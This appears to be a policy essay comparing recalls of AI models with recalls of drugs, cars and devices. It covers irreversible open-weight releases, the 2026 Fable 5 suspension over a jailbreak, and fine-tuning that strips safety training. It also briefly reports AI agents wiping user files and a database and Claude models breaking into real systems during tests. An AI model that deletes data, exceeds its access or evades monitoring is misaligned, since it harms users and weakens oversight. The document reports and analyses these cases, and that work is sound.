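The AI company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an open-weight model in October 2022. The model's developers had trained it on images from LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned pictures on the web. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures.

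Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, its main host, in late August 2024. If the Stanford report was the reason, the recognition delay was 14 months and the decision delay was eight months. Runway gave no detailed explanation, so the connection is plausible but not certain.

The removal broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's address. Developers could fix them by changing the address, because another Hugging Face account soon offered a copy, labelled as a mirror of the deleted one. The licence allowed people to pass the model on. LAION published a cleaned version of its list that same August, but this could not change a model already trained on the old list.

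Google's removal of Gemma was faster and narrower. Gemma is a family of open-weight language models that anyone could try on AI Studio, a Google website for developers. On 30 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had produced a false rape allegation against her. Within days Google took Gemma off AI Studio, saying that non-developers had been asking it factual questions, which was not its purpose (TechCrunch, *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Blackburn accuses model of defamation*, 2025).

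| | What the removal ended | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Downloads from Runway's page | Mirrors, private copies and modified versions |
| Gemma | Use through the AI Studio website | Google's API for developers, official downloads and existing copies |

The removal made casual visitors less likely to mistake Gemma for a reference work, but Google had not tried to withdraw the model as a whole. An app built on the same version of Gemma could still produce the same false allegation. By Google's count, people had downloaded Gemma models 150 million times and published more than 70,000 variants by May 2025.

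### Why a released model is beyond recall

A developer that wanted to recall an open-weight model would not know how many copies existed. Gemma's 150 million downloads do not show how many people use it, since one programmer may download the same file repeatedly and one download may serve a whole company. Carmakers recalling Takata airbags could calculate a completion rate even though half of their addresses were out of date, but the developer of an open-weight model has no reliable total number of copies from which to calculate one.

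Modified versions make the search harder. Developers often fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The resulting file works much like the original but has a different fingerprint, so a website that blocks only exact copies will let it through. People also merge two models into one, or compress a model to run on cheaper hardware. After several such changes, even the person running the model may not know which earlier models it came from.

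Fine-tuning can remove safeguards as well. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Stable Diffusion's safeguard was even easier to disable, because the filter that blanks out explicit pictures is a separate program that a user can turn off by changing a line of code.

Developers lose their last means of control when a model runs offline. Someone running Stable Diffusion at home sends no data to anyone, so the developer cannot refuse a request, see misuse or force an update. Changing the licence affects only people who choose to comply or who can be traced and taken to court.

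Regulators have some control over the largest downloadable models because few people can run them on their own computers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a file of about four gigabytes that runs on a gaming computer, but the most capable open-weight models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, and Moonshot has published stronger versions since. At one byte per parameter it would fill about a terabyte, and running it at a useful speed takes a server with several specialised chips. Most people therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which a government can order to stop offering it. That could end most casual use of a dangerous model within days, but it would do little about a criminal group or a foreign state with its own servers, and these may be the users a government worries about most.

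### The case for releasing models anyway

The LAION-5B case is a good argument for openness. Thiel could find the abuse images because the list was public, whereas outsiders can't check the training data of most hosted models. Releasing a model's weights lets researchers probe the model without asking permission and repeat an experiment on the same version years later, though it doesn't by itself reveal the training data.

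No single owner can take away an open-weight model. A hospital or small company that builds on a hosted model may lose it at short notice, as users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. Either can keep working if it has its own copy of an open-weight model, and the hospital can keep patients' data on its own machines.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept that developers cannot rescind access to a released model. They argue for measuring marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with hosted models and older tools. For Grok's kind of misuse, hosted models compare less favourably than one might expect, because a hosted tool with weak safeguards gave image editing to millions of people who would never have installed Stable Diffusion. However, X could stop its tool from producing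 the images once it chose to, whereas a developer cannot withdraw a released model that turns out to be worse than it believed.

### Checks that have to come before release

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to run more safety tests. Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The tests had to cover both how the model behaved as released and how it might behave after other people modified it.

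OpenAI's researchers therefore took the role of an attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, and added little to what existing open models could do in biology. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August. The test is a sensible substitute for a recall plan, but it reflects only the methods and tools of its day, and someone may find a better way to fine-tune the same file two years later.

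Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce their other abilities. They could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so the method is weaker against a user who can find the right documents.

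Developers can also release in stages. OpenAI published its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, looking for misuse before releasing each larger version. A developer today could offer a model through its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if nothing serious turned up. During those months, the developer could still roll back the model if it found a fault.

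Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100 new models have a serious fault. If tests before release catch six of them and a hosted trial catches two of the remaining four, two faulty models will still end up on people's computers permanently. The checks would have prevented most of the harm, but everyone would have had to wait for the 90 sound models. They would do less against misuse that users hide during the trial, and nothing about developers who skip the checks.

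### An agent that overwrote a user's files

A hosted model can cause lasting damage too if it acts as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data after making cascading mistakes* (Edwards, 2025) describes one such case. In July 2025 a product manager asked Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets a model run commands, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Windows can rename a file when told to move it into a folder that doesn't exist, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.

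Google could have shut down the model immediately, but that would not have restored any of the lost files. In the second case in Edwards's article, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database, but the customer recovered the data by restoring an earlier version. To avoid permanent losses from an agent's mistakes, someone has to keep backups that the agent cannot delete, or make it ask before it overwrites anything.

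## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US government restricted access to both because officials feared that Fable 5 could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic switched them off for every customer that night. Nobody had confirmed any injury from Fable 5 at that point, whereas users had made millions of sexualised pictures with Grok's image tool before X restricted it.

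Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations use it to find software flaws before attackers do. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and most of the times of day come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

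| 2026 (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon warns officials that its researchers have found a jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control directive from the Commerce Department |
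| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| Friday 26 June | Commerce allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The directive required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the models inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well, although the directive had not ordered a worldwide shutdown.

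The government decided less than a day after Amazon's warning, and access to the two models ended within five hours of the directive. This was faster than the GPT-4o rollback because Anthropic only had to stop offering them, and its other models stayed available.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Amazon's researchers used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. Amazon's warning is somewhat more credible because the company is a major investor in Anthropic, and a shutdown would hurt its investment.

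David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). Officials also told Amodei that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak, according to a Politico report cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). One senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

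Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, said that the weaknesses were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. When Anthropic later tested this, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, identified the same weaknesses. All eight models it tried could reproduce the demonstration of an attack.

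The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Even by the official's account, the company had less than a day to study the problem.

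Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending computer systems ask every day. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, finds the government's case persuasive, on the grounds that if officials believed foreigners could obtain dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later.

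Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the best evidence on either side. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable 5 protects nobody. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Someone who developed the method further might have gained access to abilities that the weaker models lack. Officials had reason to worry about this, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

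The government has given little evidence for its view. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since a strong safeguard may still be too weak for a very capable model, but together they make it harder to see why the matter was so urgent.

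Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Evidence of this would explain the urgency, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Some critics suspected a political motive instead. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection.

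### When the withdrawal may be the mistake

No injury from Fable 5 is known, so there is no recognition delay to measure. Officials acted because they feared what the model could do, and the main risk was that they had withdrawn a useful product for no good reason.

Honda and Toyota also acted before any known injury in their latest Takata recalls, but they had found signs of degradation, and owners kept their cars. Fable 5's customers lost access immediately, and experts disputed the evidence for withdrawing it.

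A simple rule describes the choice. Withdrawing a model is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *h* is the harm per day that a withdrawal would prevent if it is, and *c* is the cost of each day without the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that *c* is $20 million and *h* is $1 billion. Officials should then withdraw the model if they see more than a 2% chance that the danger is real, and they can investigate afterwards. But if attackers could do 95% of the same damage with other models, *h* falls to $50 million and the threshold rises to 40%.

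A withdrawal also prevents less harm as other models catch up. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind. Holding back one model for those months could still be useful if defenders used the time to repair software, but this withdrawal took the model away from defenders too.

Officials could have limited the harm from a mistaken suspension by keeping it short. A hosted model can be restored almost as fast as it is withdrawn, and Fable 5 was back the day after Commerce lifted the controls. But the decision to lift them took 18 days, and checking whether weaker models could do the same things should have taken much less time. A three-day suspension would still have given the government time to test Anthropic's main claim, and customers would have lost access for a sixth as many days.

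Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. The argument is plausible if suspensions last 18 days, as this one did. If researchers reported 20 narrow jailbreaks of a model each year and each led to a separate suspension of that length, the model would be offline for 360 days.

Regulators therefore need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones, as the FDA does when it grades recalls by hazard. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that gives Amazon's finding a low score, and the finding would score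 low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. But a government using such a scale would at least have to explain which rating it disputed.

### What the shutdown cost

Customers had no time to prepare. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform around Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or another company's model, but software built around one model may need changes and new tests before it works well with another.

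The loss may have been more serious for people who protect computer systems. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The executives had an interest in getting their tools back, but the problem they described is real. Removing a product that protects people can also cause harm, as with the Philips ventilators.

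Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that defenders have a limited time to strengthen their systems before attackers make full use of such models. A delay of two or three weeks matters more if that time is short. The damage is hard to measure, because a company that is hacked months later will rarely know whether Mythos 5 would have found the weakness first.

Politicians abroad were alarmed that Washington could cut off their hospitals and companies from American AI models overnight. Nolan quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also warned against relying too much on American providers. One response is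 to use open-weight models, but nobody can recall these if they turn out to be dangerous.

The shutdown may also discourage companies from reporting problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. If a developer expects a report of a narrow jailbreak to lead to a worldwide shutdown, it has a reason not to disclose the next one, and officials would take longer to learn of serious jailbreaks.

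### The new classifier

Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a better classifier. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. The new one blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier still reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic thinks Amazon's jailbreak was one of these. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not give a rate in its announcement, but even a low rate can produce many false alarms, as in OpenAI's search for users in distress. If one coding request in 10,000 used the technique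 and the classifier wrongly blocked one harmless request in 100, it would block about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days of the model's return, users complained about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic said it would work on telling misuse from legitimate requests. Until it does, people who have the model back will still be without some of the uses they lost in the withdrawal. Whether the restrictions protect them depends on the disputed point about weaker models, since an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try one of those.

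### Export controls as a way to withdraw a model

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that new rules usually need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The department had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product. Kessler told Congress that these letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that a licence application would.

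It is doubtful whether the law covers this use. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot user sees only the model's answers, not its parameters, so no technology has been released. The rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can obtain part of the technology without the parameters, by training their own models on many of Claude's answers.

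*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another basis, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

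Legion LegalTech sued to cancel the order, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. A judge may now have little to decide, and the department's reading of the law may go untested.

### Powers designed for unsafe products

In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, if the Commission considers this "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales.

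The Commission can demand safety measures only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole. Oddly, the article does not attach this condition to a withdrawal, though a court would probably expect good evidence for that harsher step too. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts and give them access to the model. These powers became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them in June. If they had been in force, the experts could have tested Anthropic's claim about weaker models before anyone lost access.

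American regulators of physical products can also force a maker's hand, usually after hearing its side.

| Power | Usual grounds | When the company can object |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | National security | After the order |
| Article 93 | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | Before the request, if the Commission opens a dialogue |
| Withdrawal of a drug's approval | The drug is unsafe or ineffective | Before the decision, except in an emergency |
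| Device recall order | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | After an order to stop distribution, but before the recall order |
| Vehicle recall order | Safety defect or breach of a standard | Before the final order |

The closest match to the Fable 5 order is the US health secretary's emergency power to suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard. The secretary must then offer the maker a quick hearing. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood. An equivalent power over AI models would let officials act within hours but require them to defend their evidence soon afterwards. Days before the shutdown, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

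### Use of these powers since June

No second export-control order against an AI model has become public. This is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for a car recall, because the orders are sent in confidential letters and the public learned of the first one from Anthropic and the press.

The government may not need to send another. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the administration's request, and released it more widely in July. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this amounts to "a de-facto licensing regime".

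The Commission has not used Article 93 to withdraw a model either. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations in December or January. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

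## What the cases share and where AI differs

An off switch shortens only the remedy delay. In the table, "est." marks an estimate, and an asterisk marks a delay that depends on a disputed date.

| Case | Reach | Recognition delay | Decision delay | Remedy delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | 80 million people (est.) | 25 months* | 39 months* | Weeks (est.) | Heart attacks and strokes already suffered |
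| Takata airbags | 67 million US inflators | 10 years* | 11 months* | Over 11 years, unfinished | 4.8 million US vehicles with a defective inflator |
| Philips breathing machines | 15 million machines | Up to 4 years* (est.) | 3 years* | Nearly 5 years by May 2026, unfinished | Ventilators awaiting a remedy |
| Medtronic heart leads | 268,000 leads | 2½ years* (est.) | Up to 8 months* | Days for new implants, years for old ones | Leads in patients' hearts |
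| Tesla beta 10.3 | 11,704 cars | Under a day | Hours | 5 days | 17 cars |
| Tesla Autopilot | 2 million cars | Over 4 years* | 18 months* | 4 months to reach 90% | Crashes in cars with the new software |
| Waymo and school buses | 3,067 cars | Under 38 days (est.) | Within the same 38 days | 18 days | Further violations |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million computers | Under 78 minutes | Within the same 78 minutes | 10 days to reach 99% | Cancelled flights, postponed operations |
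| GPT-4o update | 500 million weekly users | 3 days | Under a day | 1 day | Sycophancy in the restored version |
| GPT-4o and mental health | 800 million weekly ChatGPT users | Up to 17 months* | 3 months* | 15 days for most users, 350 for the last developers | Suspected injuries, attached users |
| Grok image tool | 3 million sexualised images (est.) | Up to 5 days | 11 days* | Under a day on X, incomplete elsewhere | Saved copies |
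| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Unknown number of copies | 14 months | 8 months* | Endless | Mirrors and private copies |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown number of customers | No known injury | Under a day | 5 hours | Customers' losses while it was offline |

Being able to stop all use of the product at once would have helped Vioxx patients almost not at all, since most of them probably stopped taking the drug within weeks of its withdrawal. It would have helped drivers with Takata airbags far more. Of the 28 American deaths, NHTSA has confirmed 21 since October 2015. Some of those crashes may have happened before then, but instantly repairing every affected car that year would have prevented the rest.

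A fault can take years to recognise even when the product is quick to fix. Tesla could send new software to most of two million cars within months, but investigators did not have good evidence of a pattern in the Autopilot crashes for more than four years. People recognised faults within days when they could see them directly, as when computers crashed or a chatbot praised an absurd business plan, but took years when each injury looked like ordinary bad luck.

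The table probably makes AI look better than it is. It includes only problems that somebody noticed, so it would miss a model that gave millions of people slightly worse advice. ChatGPT has also been public for only about four years, so no harm from it can yet have taken ten years to recognize, as the Takata fault did, even if one eventually will.

Companies decided fastest when they had a replacement available. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o, and Tesla could restore earlier software, but Merck had no safer version of Vioxx to sell. The lack of a replacement cannot explain every delay, since Medtronic had an older, sturdier lead on sale throughout.

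### Eighty million people in about a day

Vioxx reached about 80 million people in 64 months, an average of 1.25 million new patients a month. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users who each open it once a week, with their visits spread evenly over the seven days. About 71 million people then arrive each day. If a new version replaces the old one everywhere at once, it reaches 80 million people in

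80 ÷ (500 ÷ 7) ≈ 1.1 days.

Real users don't visit on such a regular schedule. If 300 million of them opened the chatbot on any given day, the new version would reach 80 million in under seven hours. A gradual release would take longer, about 1.6 days if the developer moved users to the new version at a steady pace over 24 hours and they visited once a week as before. These differences hardly affect the comparison with Vioxx, which took about 1,960 days to reach as many people.

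But a day of using a chatbot and months of taking a drug are not equivalent exposures. In British medical records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found no clear increase in cardiovascular risk among patients who had taken Vioxx continuously for up to three months. The risk was 28% higher after three to six months and 25% higher after longer use. Many of the 80 million people who took Vioxx may have stopped before it could harm them much.

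Comparing products by person-years of use is fairer than comparing them by number of users, but it counts a day of brief use the same as a day of continuous exposure. About two million people were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it. If that number had been constant, total use would have come to about 10.7 million person-years. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached at most 5.5 million person-years in four days, about half as much. But a daily tablet acts around the clock, and if the average user chatted for ten minutes a day, the update amounted to about 38,000 years of conversation.

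Whether the number of users or the length of use matters more depends on how the harm arises. If the harm takes three months of use to develop, nobody suffers it during a four-day release, however many people use the model. If a single answer can cause it, such as one recommending a dangerous dose of medicine, the number of users matters more, and many people could be harmed in four days. A developer has longer to withdraw the model when harm builds up slowly, but the first months of monitoring will not reveal that harm.

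### How large a comparison has to be

A large user base can also make harm easier to detect. Investigators can give the old version of a model to one group and the new version to another, then count the injuries in each. If the true injury rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and both are small, each group needs approximately

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. This gives the comparison 80% power at the 5% level. It will detect a real difference of that size four times out of five, and if there is no difference, it will wrongly report one only one time in twenty. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the false alarms and 0.84 sets the chance of detection.

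| Rate with the old version | Rate with the new version | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 431,000 |
| 9 per 100,000 | 18 per 100,000 | 261,000 |
| 9 per 100,000 | 9.9 per 100,000 | 18.3 million |

VIGOR, the trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, had about 4,000 patients in each group. That was enough to detect a fivefold difference in heart attacks, but probably too few to detect an increase of a fifth, which would take about 431,000 people in each group. A chatbot with 500 million users could fill two groups of that size with less than 0.2% of its users.

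The last two rows use a rough worldwide annual suicide rate. In one month, investigators would see only a twelfth as many deaths as in a year, so they would need twelve times as many people. To detect a 10% increase in suicides in that time, they would need about 220 million people in each group, and the two groups together would include most of the service's users. Even with data from the largest chatbot, investigators could not quickly detect a small increase in something so rare.

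The formula also assumes that investigators learn of every injury. If they hear of only one in ten, both rates fall tenfold and the 431,000 becomes 4.3 million. Such underreporting is normal in medicine. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. False alarms also raise the figure. If a detection system wrongly flags another 0.1% of people in both groups, it nearly doubles from 431,000 to 823,000.

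Random assignment corrects an unfair comparison between heavy users and everyone else, but a larger sample does not. Developers already use random assignment in their A/B tests.

### How developers could find hidden harm

Developers lose their comparison group when everyone moves to the new version. They could keep a small, randomly chosen share of users on the old version for several months. With 500 million users, a 0.1% share would be half a million people, enough to detect a rise in the rate of a problem from 0.1% to 0.12%. These people would wait longer for improvements, and some would resent it, but they would also avoid any hidden fault in the new version.

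A staged rollout provides the same comparison before most users have the new version. Suppose an update raises the rate of some injury from 0.1% to 0.12% a month. If the developer releases it to 1% of 500 million users for a month, it causes about 1,000 extra injuries and provides enough data to reveal the problem. If everyone gets it, it causes about 100,000 in the same month. However, staging also delays every good update by a month for most users.

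The people in a trial must also resemble the eventual users. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) says that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 gave time to assess the model's capabilities. A preview like this may show that a model is good at hacking, but it is unlikely to show much about emotional dependence, because the trusted partners who take part are not a representative sample of people who confide in chatbots.

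Large groups are of little use if nobody records what happens to the people in them. The British database used in the Vioxx study covers 21.5 million patients, and a doctor's records could contain both the prescription and the heart attack. With a chatbot, this information is split between the developer, which knows who used which version, and the health service, which knows who fell ill.

An independent body could match the two sets of records for users who agree, and give the developer only the totals for each group. It would need to know which version each person used and how much, but not what they wrote. If 1% of 500 million users agreed, 5 million people would take part. They might be healthier or more careful than other users. This would limit how widely the findings apply, but would not bias a comparison between two randomly assigned versions.

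This would still not show whether chatbots in general are harmful, because both groups would be using one. It would also take time, since illnesses enter medical records only after people see a doctor. Linked records therefore suit a slow harm, like the one suspected in GPT-4o, better than a fault that must be found within days.

### What developers miss in their own records

A hosted model can leave a record of everything it does, which should make defects easier to recognise quickly, provided somebody searches the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

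Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July 2026. In August, staff gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months without knowing it.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or 2%, for Claude to review. The only serious cases it found were the same four. This is fairly good evidence that break-ins of this kind were rare, but weaker evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no trace of internet access or that Claude would fail to recognise in another copy of itself.

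Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models. The gap led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

In October 2026 METR published a review of another part of that assessment. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

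The reviewers did not think the company could confidently rule out misalignment from its evidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version of the assessment, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Their criticism is more credible than praise would have been under the same terms.

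If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it may rise with each new model, and the developer would need better ways to detect misbehaviour before it does. Detection may instead be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

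Outside reviews also take time. In November METR published a second review of the risk that models could speed up AI research, this time with access to extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared 113 days after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had released newer models by then.

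### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The law can require developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents, much as it requires reports from makers of cars and medical devices.

| Rules | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovering it, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the riskiest general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days after learning that its model was involved |
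| US vehicle rules | A safety defect | 5 working days after determining that it exists |
| US device rules | A device that may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction that could do so if it recurred | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

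- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The second category is narrow because a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

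SB 53 deals with disasters, whereas most of the suspected AI injuries in the table affected people one at a time. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves over a year, its developer would probably not have to report it, because the deaths would be separate incidents and the chatbot would have done none of the things the law lists. The flattering GPT-4o update and Grok's images of undressed people would also have fallen outside the law's definition.

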